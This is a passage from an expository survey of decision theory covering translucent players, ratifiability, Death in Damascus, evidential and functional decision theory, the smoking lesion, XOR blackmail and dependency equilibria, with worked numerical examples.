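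But separate choices can be correlated, as with the twins, who choose in separate rooms, and Colin and Matt, who can match without communicating. Aumann and Brandenburger consider it dubious to simply assume that a player's beliefs about different opponents are independent. When players choose simultaneously, neither act can affect the other, but this justifies holding the other player's act fixed only if an agent should consider nothing but the effects of its own act.

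A player's policy can affect an opponent's choice even when the two move simultaneously. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine that one player "finds out" the other's strategy, perhaps from experience of earlier plays. Colin may have watched Rowena drive a hundred times and know that she goes straight 40% of the time. He still doesn't know her next move when he chooses, and that move cannot change his. But her policy has already affected his choice through the record of her earlier games. She can hold his belief about her fixed when she chooses a single action, but not when she chooses the policy that produced the record.

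### Translucent players

Sometimes a player's decision leaks before the other player has acted. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players opaque if a change in one player's strategy would not change the others' strategies, and translucent if it might. Their example is a pair of firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board. It believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will sue too if this happens.

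If r is 1, the penalty is 20 and ε is 10%, a firm that expects the other not to sue gets 0 by also refraining. Suing would get it 1 with the other firm held fixed, but once it takes the leak into account, suing is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so neither firm sues.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, show exactly where this departs from the ordinary test. They give a player a separate belief μ(s, s′) about the others for each pair of strategies, where s is the strategy the player intends and s′ is the one actually played. The intended strategy s is a best response if

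E[u(s)] under μ(s, s) ≥ E[u(s′)] under μ(s, s′), for every s′

The ordinary definition is the special case where μ(s, s′) is the same for every s′. Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, which are closer to evidential decision theory, also let a player's belief about the other player vary with the player's own action.

In Capraro and Halpern's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Someone who intends to cooperate expects the other to cooperate with probability β, but to detect a switch to defection with probability α and defect in return. The expected payoff is βb − c for cooperating and (1 − α)βb for defecting, so cooperating is better exactly when αβb > c. For opaque players α is zero, so cooperating is never better.

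The formula fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger, though other explanations would fit it too. In most of these experiments the players are anonymous and communicate only through computers, so the other person has nothing to detect. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over their beliefs about being detected from everyday life, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They concede that such beliefs are arguably inappropriate in the laboratory. In that setting, translucency explains why people cooperate but doesn't give them a good reason to.

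Without the assumption that players are opaque, rationality alone can exclude far fewer strategies. Suppose that each player is rational, believes that the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, believes that the others believe this, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that if a switch leaves the others' strategies and beliefs fixed, the players can use exactly the rationalizable strategies, which are best responses to some belief about opponents who also play rationalizable strategies. If a switch may change the others in any way, one can exclude a strategy only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. One then repeats the test on the remaining strategies. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives because it can yield 3, while defection can yield as little as 1. Both actions in Chicken also survive.

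A defender of Nash equilibrium can reply that the firms' game is incomplete because it omits the leak. If Colin sees Rowena's move before he moves, for example, his strategy is a plan such as "swerve if she goes straight, and go straight if she swerves". The deviation test holds this plan constant, so it correctly gives her 7 for going straight and 2 for swerving. Halpern and Pass considered adding leaks to the game this way. They found that one would have to specify the probability of every leak, that players could react endlessly to leaks about reactions, and that what a player "intends" becomes unclear if any plan can still change. Where a complete description is possible, the Nash player holds the opponent's plan fixed and lets the opponent's move vary.

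## Ratifiability: choosing while the evidence of the decision stays fixed

In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares her strategy with the alternatives while holding the other players' strategies fixed. A single agent can test its own decision similarly. It supposes that it has finally decided on an option, works out what it could infer from that decision, and asks whether it would still prefer to carry the option out. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this test in the early 1980s and called an option that passes it ratifiable.

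### The test

To test an option A, the agent supposes that A is its final decision. It updates its beliefs on that supposition, so that each hypothesis K about things outside its influence gets the probability P(K | A). It then uses these updated beliefs to calculate the expected utility of performing A and of performing each alternative B. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes the result for B as

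U(B | A) = Σ P(Kᵢ | A) · U(B and Kᵢ)

Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every B.

The supposed decision to do A affects only the probabilities, P(K | A), which the agent holds fixed while it compares acts. These probabilities reflect everything it has inferred from deciding on A, so the acts differ only in their utilities. To test a different option B, the agent starts again with P(K | B). In the template f(y, x), the supposed decision is x, the act is y, and a ratifiable option is a fixed point. Ordinary causal decision theory also uses the same probabilities for every act, but it takes them from the agent's current credences.

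In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs in dollars are as follows.

| Supposed final decision | Probability of the million | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever decision the agent supposes it has made, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option. Defection is likewise the only ratifiable option for the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each twin does better by defecting whatever she expects the other to do.

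### Deciding and performing

Jeffrey's theory was evidential, so it recommended one-boxing and cooperation between twins. He came to think these answers were wrong, but he wanted to correct them without bringing in causation. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986), he tried to do this by treating a decision as a separate event that comes before the act, and by advising the agent to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

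The ratifiability test needs to separate the decision from the act. If a prisoner supposes that she stays silent, she can't then ask what she would get by confessing, because confessing now has probability zero. If she supposes only that she has decided to stay silent, there is still a small chance that she will confess, so she can compare the two acts.

In Jeffrey's example, two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each thinks the other will almost certainly make the same choice, so silence is better news than confession. But suppose that once a prisoner has decided, acting against her decision would give her no further evidence about what the other will do. If she has decided to stay silent, she expects the other to stay silent whatever she does, and confessing would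 shorten her sentence by a year. If she has decided to confess, she expects the other to confess whatever she does, and staying silent would lengthen her sentence by six years, so only confessing is ratifiable.

This argument depends on what could make her act against her final decision. Jeffrey's examples were a cerebral haemorrhage and a secret dose of sodium pentothal. A change of mind doesn't count, because it would mean the decision was not final. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that whatever interfered with one prisoner's decision might well interfere with the other's. Her act would then remain evidence about his even after she had taken her decision into account, so silence would be ratifiable and confessing would not. Jeffrey still thought that she should confess, so by 1983 he had given up the claim that the ratifiable acts are always the right ones.

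Sobel doubts that two prisoners would suffer such accidents together, and he offers a more natural case. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal exactly when there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some only if the signal influences him. If he decided to stay in his seat but found himself going anyway, he would conclude that the signal had worked and that there was popcorn. Only going is therefore ratifiable by Jeffrey's test, but he should stay, because he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

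Skyrms's formula avoids these difficulties because it evaluates every act with the probabilities that follow from the decision, ignoring the news that an accidental act would bring. Confessing is then the only ratifiable option, even in van Fraassen's version. In the cinema example, both going and staying are ratifiable, so the man needs a way to choose between them. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, proposes choosing the ratifiable option with the highest ordinary causal expected utility, which here is staying.

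However, the formula works only if someone has already separated the facts that the agent can influence from those that it can't. Jeffrey had hoped to do without this causal judgment. Skyrms acknowledges that once one has made it, it is simplest to maximize causal expected utility directly. Ratifiability in this form uses causal decision theory's distinction between fixed and movable facts, and adds a condition on the agent's credences.

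### Death in Damascus

That condition matters most when each decision is evidence for choosing something else. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes in full the standard example, which comes from Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there because Aleppo was the place in Death's appointment book. Death had written the book weeks earlier by predicting where the man would be.

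Suppose that the man knows all this and that Death predicts perfectly. Surviving is worth 1 to him and dying 0, and the journey to Aleppo reduces his payoff by 0.1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.9 | −0.1 |

If he supposes that he has decided to stay, he is certain that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0 and going is worth 0.9, so staying is not ratifiable. If he supposes that he has decided to go, he is certain that Death will be in Aleppo. Going is then worth −0.1 and staying is worth 1, so going is not ratifiable either.

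Before he decides, let a be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since Death predicts perfectly, a is also his credence that Death will be there. His expected utilities are

EU(stay) = a

EU(go) = 0.9(1 − a) − 0.1a = 0.9 − a

Going is better when a is below 0.45, staying is better when a is above it, and the two are equal at 0.45. So if the man becomes more confident that he will choose whichever act currently looks better, his credence will move towards 0.45 from either side.

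### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms developed a general theory of this kind of deliberation. The agent has a credence in each of its possible acts. These credences affect its beliefs about the world, the beliefs affect the expected utilities of the acts, and the expected utilities in turn change the credences. One of his rules for the last step, which Harper cites, is

new P(A) = (k · P(A) + gain(A)) / (k + Σ gain(B))

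where the sum runs over all the acts. The gain of an act is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds the current average over all the acts, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The number k represents caution, and a higher k makes the credences change more slowly. With k equal to 1, this is the same adjustment that Nash used in his 1951 proof.

Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.2 in going. Going is then worth 0.7 and staying 0.2, for an average of 0.3, so going has a gain of 0.4. With k equal to 1, his new credence is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The next step takes it to about 0.44, and further steps bring it ever closer to 0.45.

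Armendt considers a wider class of rules, which raise the probability of an act only if it looks better than the agent's current expectation. In Death in Damascus, such rules always lead to the equilibrium if the credences change continuously. If the credences change in steps, they may overshoot and swing back and forth, but the swings die out if the steps shrink suitably over time. Armendt favors deliberating this way because he thinks a rational choice should rest on all the agent's relevant beliefs at the time, including those that come from the deliberation itself.

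The process can also run on evidential expected utilities. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that in Newcomb's problem, the agent then nearly always becomes certain of one-boxing if each act remains equally strong evidence about the prediction throughout. Skyrms also considered an agent whose acts become weaker evidence about the prediction as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. Deliberation can then reach an equilibrium in which the agent is still undecided. The dynamics don't determine which facts to hold fixed, because they need a rule for evaluating acts at every step.

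At his equilibrium, the man in Damascus assigns an expected utility of 0.45 to each act. He will get less than that, because Death has foreseen his act and he will die in either city, with a payoff of 0 or −0.1. The 0.45 reflects his uncertainty about where Death is, which he loses as soon as he knows which act he is choosing.

### Mixed acts and the existence of ratifiable options

Harper argues that the man should randomize. He assumes that Death can predict the probabilities with which the man chooses but not the outcome of the random device. Let y be the man's probability of going to Aleppo and x the same probability as Death predicts it. If Death goes to Aleppo with probability x, the man's expected payoff is

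f(y, x) = 0.9y + x − 2xy

An extra unit of y changes the payoff by 0.9 − 2x, which is zero when x is 0.45. The only ratifiable option is therefore to go with probability 0.45. The man's expected payoff is then 0.45, since he survives 49.5% of the time and travel lowers his payoff by 0.045 on average. Going with probability 0.475 would yield slightly more, 0.45125, if Death's prediction changed to match, but the ratifiability test holds the prediction fixed. If Death instead always went to the city the man was more likely to choose, as an opponent in a zero-sum game would, the man's best mixture would be half and half.

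Randomizing also answers an objection that Skyrms raised with a shell game. A very good predictor has placed money under three shells, and the agent may take what is under one of them. If the predictor expected the agent to choose shell 1, it put 10 cents there and nothing under the others. If it expected shell 2, it put $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expected shell 3, it put $20 there and $200 under shell 2. The only ratifiable pure act is to take shell 1, for 10 cents. But choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it is worth about $73.

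Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that an agent who can randomize always has a ratifiable option, given finitely many pure acts and states and two conditions. First, randomizing must not itself affect the results, so that a mixture of two acts leads to the same mixture of their results. Second, randomizing must provide no evidence of its own, so that the agent's beliefs given a mixture are the weighted average of its beliefs given the pure acts. For example, a man who goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45 expects Death there with probability 0.45.

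The proof resembles the proof that Nash equilibria exist. For each mixture x, Halpern considers the set of mixtures that would be best if the agent had the beliefs that follow from deciding on x. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two of its members also belongs to it. Expected utility varies continuously with the decision and the act. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that can assign several outputs to one input, then implies that some mixture belongs to its own set and is therefore ratifiable.

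Halpern shows why the condition on evidence is necessary by changing the problem of the two closed boxes, in which the predictor puts the money in whichever box it expects the agent not to take. In his version the boxes are red and blue, and if the predictor expects the agent to randomize, it puts the money in the red box. An agent who has decided to randomize would therefore do better to take the red box for certain. Neither pure choice is ratifiable either, so the agent has no ratifiable option.

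A penalty for randomizing can also leave an agent with no ratifiable option. In Death in Damascus, even a tiny penalty makes every mixture worse than at least one of the pure acts, and neither pure act is ratifiable. Harper regards cases with no ratifiable option as pathological and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomizing is not pathological, because randomizing takes mental effort.

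The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* suggests a different way to secure mixed options. It treats an agent's options as the states of mind that deliberation can produce, both decisions and states of indecision. Being undecided between two acts then serves as a mixture without the agent needing a coin, and it is ratifiable in cases like Death in Damascus. However, as the post notes, someone could still punish the agent for being undecided, so the problem of penalized mixtures returns.

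### Correlated and Nash equilibrium

Ratifiability also connects a single agent's choices with equilibrium in games. Skyrms proves a lemma about an agent who knows that she will receive some information, update on it, and then maximize expected utility. She also knows which act she would choose after each possible piece of information, even where two acts tie. Under these conditions, she already expects to choose an option that is ratifiable by her present beliefs.

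To see why, consider all the pieces of information after which she would choose A. A is the best act given each of them, so it is also the best act if she knows only that one of them will arrive. That is all she learns by supposing that she will choose A.

In a game, the other players' choices take the place of the hypotheses K. If every player satisfies the lemma's assumptions, none of them would want to change her choice after privately learning what it will be. If they also share the same prior probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, Rowena still prefers to swerve after the mediator has told her to. If the players already know what they will all do, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Skyrms points out that Aumann relied on ratifiability, without using the term, in his 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium. Some reinforcement learners can settle only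 on ratifiable policies.

The lemma assumes a great deal of self-knowledge. An agent who meets its assumptions in Newcomb's problem must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. She then has no probabilities conditional on one-boxing, so evidential and causal decision theory can't conflict in her case. In Death in Damascus without mixtures, the assumptions contradict one another, because the man has no ratifiable act to foresee. If he knows only that he will maximize expected utility, and not how he would break a tie, his credences must already be at the equilibrium.

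### The dispute over instability and regret

Harper holds that rational agents must choose ratifiable options whenever there are any. Committing to an unratifiable option gives an agent evidence that the commitment is a mistake. Skyrms is less strict, and thinks that an agent who can see that no option is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current expected utility, even though it expects to regret the choice.

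Andy Egan renewed the dispute in 2007 with cases he offered as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and fairly confident that she won't shoot. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim.

Suppose Mary's probability of hitting would be 70% if she had decided not to shoot and 10% if she had decided to shoot. While she is almost sure that she won't shoot, shooting has an expected utility of nearly 4, so causal decision theory favours it. Once she decides to shoot, this drops to −8. Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Ratifiability excludes shooting, but it also excludes not shooting, because an agent who has decided not to shoot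 would expect a utility of 4 from shooting.

Armendt replies that Egan applies the theory's early verdict to a later decision. When Mary realizes that she is inclined to shoot, her confidence in hitting falls and causal decision theory begins to favour refraining. With the numbers above, her deliberation settles when her credence that she will shoot is one third. Her probability of hitting is then 50%, and both options are worth 0. This answers the charge that the theory tells her to shoot. It doesn't fully account for Egan's intuition, because the theory still rates shooting as highly as refraining, and many people think that Mary plainly should not shoot.

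Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce also use Skyrms's dynamics. For Arntzenius, a rational agent in such a case ends deliberation with equilibrium credences about what she will do, which he regards as a mixed decision. Joyce requires equilibrium only of the beliefs on which an agent bases her choice. Once Mary's beliefs are in equilibrium, she may pick either of the tied options, even though she will regret it when she learns which one she picked. Halpern agrees that later regret doesn't make a choice wrong if it was the best one by causal decision theory. Death in Damascus supports this view, since the man will regret either pure act and so can't use regret to choose between them.

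Other philosophers treat ratifiability as a matter of degree. With two options, one simple method is to suppose that the agent has decided on each in turn, and to measure how much better or worse that option is than the other. In Death in Damascus, staying falls short by 0.9 and going by 1.1, so staying is preferable. Mary should refrain, because refraining falls short by 4 and shooting by 8. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is preferable because it is better by $1,000, while one-boxing is worse by the same amount.

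Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) gives a related reason for counting some of the evidence an act provides. If choosing an act is evidence that the act would make things worse, that is a reason against choosing it. Evidence about what the world has already provided is irrelevant. One-boxing is evidence that the million is there, but not that taking one box improves anything, so this good news is irrelevant to the choice.

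Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the principle that an agent may always choose an option she knows to be the best. A case from Skyrms shows how the simple method above can conflict with it. A friendly demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is right, she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and if it is wrong, she gets nothing. Suppose she is nearly certain, and correct, that the demon predicted the first act. That act is then the best one, but the method favours the second, because each act beats the other if chosen, the first by 1 and the second by 2. Harper's ungraded rule selects the first act, because both acts are ratifiable and the first has the higher causal expected utility.

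## Evidential decision theory: treating correlated facts as movable

An evidential agent evaluates each act by supposing that it performs the act, updating all its beliefs on that supposition, and calculating the utility it should then expect. Its probabilities can therefore differ from act to act, whereas an agent testing for ratifiability supposes one decision and uses the resulting probabilities to evaluate every act. In the evidential agent's calculation, a fact can vary with the choice even if the choice has no effect on it.

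### Conditioning and intervening on the same graph

An evidential decision theorist chooses the act d with the highest value of

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

The causal rule uses do(D = d) where the evidential rule uses D = d. MacDermott and colleagues apply both rules to the same graph of Newcomb's problem. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow into it from the agent's disposition, but conditioning leaves that arrow in place. An agent that conditions on its choice can therefore infer its disposition from the choice, the prediction from its disposition, and the contents of the opaque box from the prediction. One can estimate these conditional expectations without assigning acts at random, by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording what they saw, did and received.

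With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the expected payoffs in dollars are

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The evidential agent therefore takes one box. In terms of f(y, x), it compares f(1, 1) with f(0, 0), so x changes along with y. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Evidential decision theorists can point out that these are the payoffs an agent should expect if it performs each act, unlike the $501,000 that an undecided causal agent assigns to taking both boxes. One-boxers also tend to end up richer, though causal decision theorists deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

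In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, let m be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used earlier,

EU(cooperate) = 3m

EU(defect) = m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. If m is 80%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. If m is 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so the evidential agent defects even though the two choices are correlated, because the correlation is too weak to make up for the points the agent loses directly by cooperating.

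### What an evidential agent holds fixed

An evidential agent holds a fact fixed if the fact's probability, given everything she has observed, is the same for every act. Her observations always meet this condition. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Once she sees the million, she is certain it is there whichever act she chooses. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 and taking only the second gives her $1,000,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both. An agent who chose a policy without first updating on what she saw could reach a different answer.

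Other facts stay fixed because the agent already knows what links them to her act. Farmers tend to irrigate when the forecast is dry, so an outsider who sees a farmer irrigating has reason to expect dry weather. But a farmer who has read the forecast, and has no other information about the weather, learns nothing more about the weather from her own decision. She uses the same probability of rain whether she irrigates or not, as a causal decision theorist would.

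### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion problem, which Skyrms published in 1980, has the same structure as Fisher's hypothesis about a smoking gene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking doesn't cause the cancer. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000.

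Suppose half of all people have the lesion, including 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers. If the agent conditions on her act, smoking is worth 207,000 and abstaining 794,000, so she abstains. If she intervenes, her probability of having the lesion stays at one half, and smoking is worth 501,000 against 500,000 for abstaining. Conditioning favours abstaining even if the lesion is only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers.

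Many philosophers take this as a counterexample to evidential decision theory, since abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Ellery Eells defended the theory by asking how the lesion leads people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a desire to smoke, which they can notice before they decide. This felt desire is the "tickle" that gives the tickle defence its name.

Suppose 90% of people with the lesion feel the desire and 10% of people without it do, and that the lesion influences smoking only through this desire. If seven in eight people with the desire smoke, and one in eight people without it do, then 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, as before. But someone who notices the desire should put her probability of having the lesion at 90% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth 109,000 and abstaining 108,000, so an evidential agent smokes.

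The causal graph and the population statistics are the same in both calculations. An evidential agent lets the lesion vary with her choice if she can't detect the desire and holds it fixed if she can, so what she holds fixed depends on how well she knows herself.

The tickle defence may also take away the theory's distinctive answer to Newcomb's problem. If an agent can detect the disposition that the predictor relied on, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent who follows a version of evidential decision theory with this defence smokes and two-boxes. Eells's argument seems to require agents with complete knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, but Huttegger argues that deliberation can produce the knowledge they need. He doesn't think his proposal always reconciles evidential and causal decision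 theory. Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem rule the defence out, because they require that nothing the agent learns about herself changes the accuracy she expects of the predictor.

### XOR blackmail

Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news", meaning that agents choose acts because they are good signs and not because they do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that he was right about the theory but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, since some rival theories also recommend one-boxing. A better test is XOR blackmail, also known as the termite dilemma. ("XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other, but not both".)

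*Termite dilemma*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a version in which a predictor known to be honest writes to the owner of a building. The letter says that either the building already has termites, which the predictor did not put there, or the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, but not both. Termites would cost the owner $1,000,000. Suppose the predictor never errs, and sends the letter whenever its statement would be true.

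| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A causal agent uses the same probability of termites for both options and refuses, because refusing saves $1,000.

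If 1% of buildings have termites, whether or not their owners would pay, then a disposition to pay affects only the cases in which the letter comes. On average, owners who would pay lose $10,990 and owners who would refuse lose $10,000. The evidential agent holds the letter fixed because she has observed it, and lets the termites vary. Yet her disposition influenced whether she received the letter and did not influence whether she had termites. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition does influence whether the million is in the box.

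An evidentialist can reply that the averages include owners who never received a letter, and this owner has received one. Among people in her position, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. If she refuses in the hope that the building is sound, she is betting against a predictor she believes to be infallible. The evidentialist can add that anyone who one-boxes because of what the act reveals should accept the same reasoning here.

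This reply is consistent, but it means the evidential agent would pay to prevent herself from following her own rule later. Before any letter arrives, she prefers to be an owner who would refuse, and she would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refusing. Similarly, causal agents in Newcomb's problem would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could before the prediction.

### Dependency equilibrium

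In a game, both players can reason evidentially at once. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, starts with a probability distribution p over pairs of actions, which may correlate the two players' choices in any way. It is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take maximizes that player's expected utility conditional on taking it. For each action a with positive probability and every alternative a′,

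Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

where the sums run over the other player's actions b. The same condition applies to the other player.

In a correlated equilibrium, p(b | a) appears on both sides of the inequality, because Rowena keeps the same beliefs about Colin when she considers disobeying the mediator. In a dependency equilibrium, she uses p(b | a′) to evaluate the alternative a′, so her beliefs about Colin change with the action she considers.

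The threshold of 5/7 gives a simple example. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperate with probability 5/14 and both defect with probability 5/14, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/7. Each player then expects the other to match her with probability 5/7 whatever she does. Both actions have an expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

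Mutual cooperation with certainty is harder to test, because defection then has probability zero and so has no conditional expected utility. Spohn's definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every pair of actions some positive probability. For example, let mutual defection have probability 1%, each mismatch 0.01%, and mutual cooperation the rest. A player who defects will then almost always find that the other has defected too, so defecting is worth about 1.04, while cooperating is worth almost 3. As the exceptions to mutual cooperation become rarer, mismatches can become negligible even among the cases of defection, and the two values approach 1 and 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium of the one-shot game.

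Spohn also proves, more generally, that any pair of pure actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In Chicken, mutual swerving qualifies because it gives each driver 6, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. No correlated equilibrium that treats the drivers alike gives them more than 5.25 each.

But Nash equilibria are also dependency equilibria, so the definition allows mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Spohn thinks rational players should choose an equilibrium that no other improves on for both of them, and he leaves open what they should do when there are several. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, allow the approximating numbers to fall below 0 or above 1. All four pure outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma then qualify, including the two in which only one player cooperates.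 Spohn's definition excludes those two because the lone cooperator gets less than the lowest payoff they could get by defecting.

*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a related concept, conditional independence equilibria, in which the modeller uses a graph whose nodes are the players to specify which dependencies to allow. These equilibria lie between Nash equilibria, where the choices are independent, and dependency equilibria.

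### Spohn's causal interpretation

If each player's choice depends on the other's, the two choices seem to cause each other. Spohn dismissed dependency equilibria for this reason when he first thought of them in 1982. He later tried to explain the dependence by adding the agent's decision to the causal graph as a separate variable, which causes the act but may also have other effects.

Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich neuroscientist offers someone $1,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her sick for three hours. A brain scanner will detect the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems impossible for her to form the intention. In Spohn's graph, the decision causes both the reward and the drinking, so deciding to drink is better than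 deciding not to, provided she doesn't expect to reconsider.

Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. If the agent made up her mind long ago and the predictor detected her decision, that decision caused both the million and the one-boxing. If the decision and the prediction only have a common cause, two-boxing is still better. Spohn grants that the story doesn't describe the predictor's method clearly enough to settle which graph is right. He still recommends smoking in Fisher's example, because no decision can cause a person to have a gene.

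In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Spohn treats each player's decision as a state that lasts for some time, so each decision can influence the other before either player acts, though the acts themselves remain causally independent. He thinks rational players should see their situation this way even if they can't communicate, because cooperating then maximizes their conditional expected utility.

This last step is the weakest. When a predictor studies an agent, there is an ordinary causal route from her decision to the prediction, but there may be none between two prisoners in separate cells. The benefits of believing in an influence are not evidence that it exists. Spohn admits being less certain here than about the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) attributes to him a less demanding explanation, in which earlier interactions between the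 players are a common cause of their actions. An evidential agent needs only a good reason to believe in the correlation. Twins have one because they think alike, even if neither has ever influenced the other.

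## Functional and updateless decision theories

An agent's choice can be strong evidence both about what her twin will do and about whether she has the smoking lesion. An evidential agent who can't detect the lesion in any other way treats the two cases alike. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only the evidence about the twin should count, because the twin's choice comes from the same reasoning as her own, while the lesion would be there whatever that reasoning concluded. In functional decision theory, an agent holds a fact fixed unless it depends on what her reasoning concludes.

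### Intervening on the output of a decision function

A functional agent thinks of her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Other people or machines may compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Both display 7,336. Neither display causes the other, but they are logically dependent because both depend on what the sum is. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not logically dependent, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

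The theory uses the same graph surgery as causal decision theory, but on a different variable. Write F(obs) for the output of the agent's decision function when she has observed obs. She chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[U | do(F(obs) = a)]

Her own act, the acts of her copies, and the predictions of anyone who has modelled the function accurately all vary with this output, as do their effects. She holds everything else fixed.

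A functional agent playing against her twin compares the outcomes of each output of their shared decision function. If it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3. If it returns "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates. She ignores the payoffs of 5 and 0 because a function can't return two different acts for the same input. In terms of f(y, x), she maximizes f(x, x), whereas a causal agent maximizes f(y, x) over y with x held fixed.

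In Newcomb's problem, her expected payoffs are the same as an evidential agent's, so she takes one box. In Death in Damascus, she accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the cost of the journey. If she had a coin whose result Death could not foresee, she would go to Aleppo with probability 0.475, a choice the ratifiability test rules out.

A functional agent smokes in the lesion problem, because no output of her decision function would give her the lesion or remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather abandon this example, since it works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires. In XOR blackmail, the arrival of the letter depends on her output, but the presence of termites does not. She refuses to pay, because owners who would refuse lose less on average. A causal agent also refuses, but treats the letter's arrival as fixed.

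Causal decision theorists object that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument assumes that the prediction should be held fixed, which is the point in dispute. If one instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off. They add that a causal agent imagines an act that differs from the output of the function that produces it, which is impossible.

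The philosopher Schwarz rejects that last charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on their paper. When a causal agent considers taking one box, she can suppose that her decision function returns "one box", but she doesn't suppose that the prediction would have been different.

### Transparent Newcomb

In functional decision theory, there is a separate output for each possible observation, and the agent uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing. A causal agent instead conditions on what she sees.

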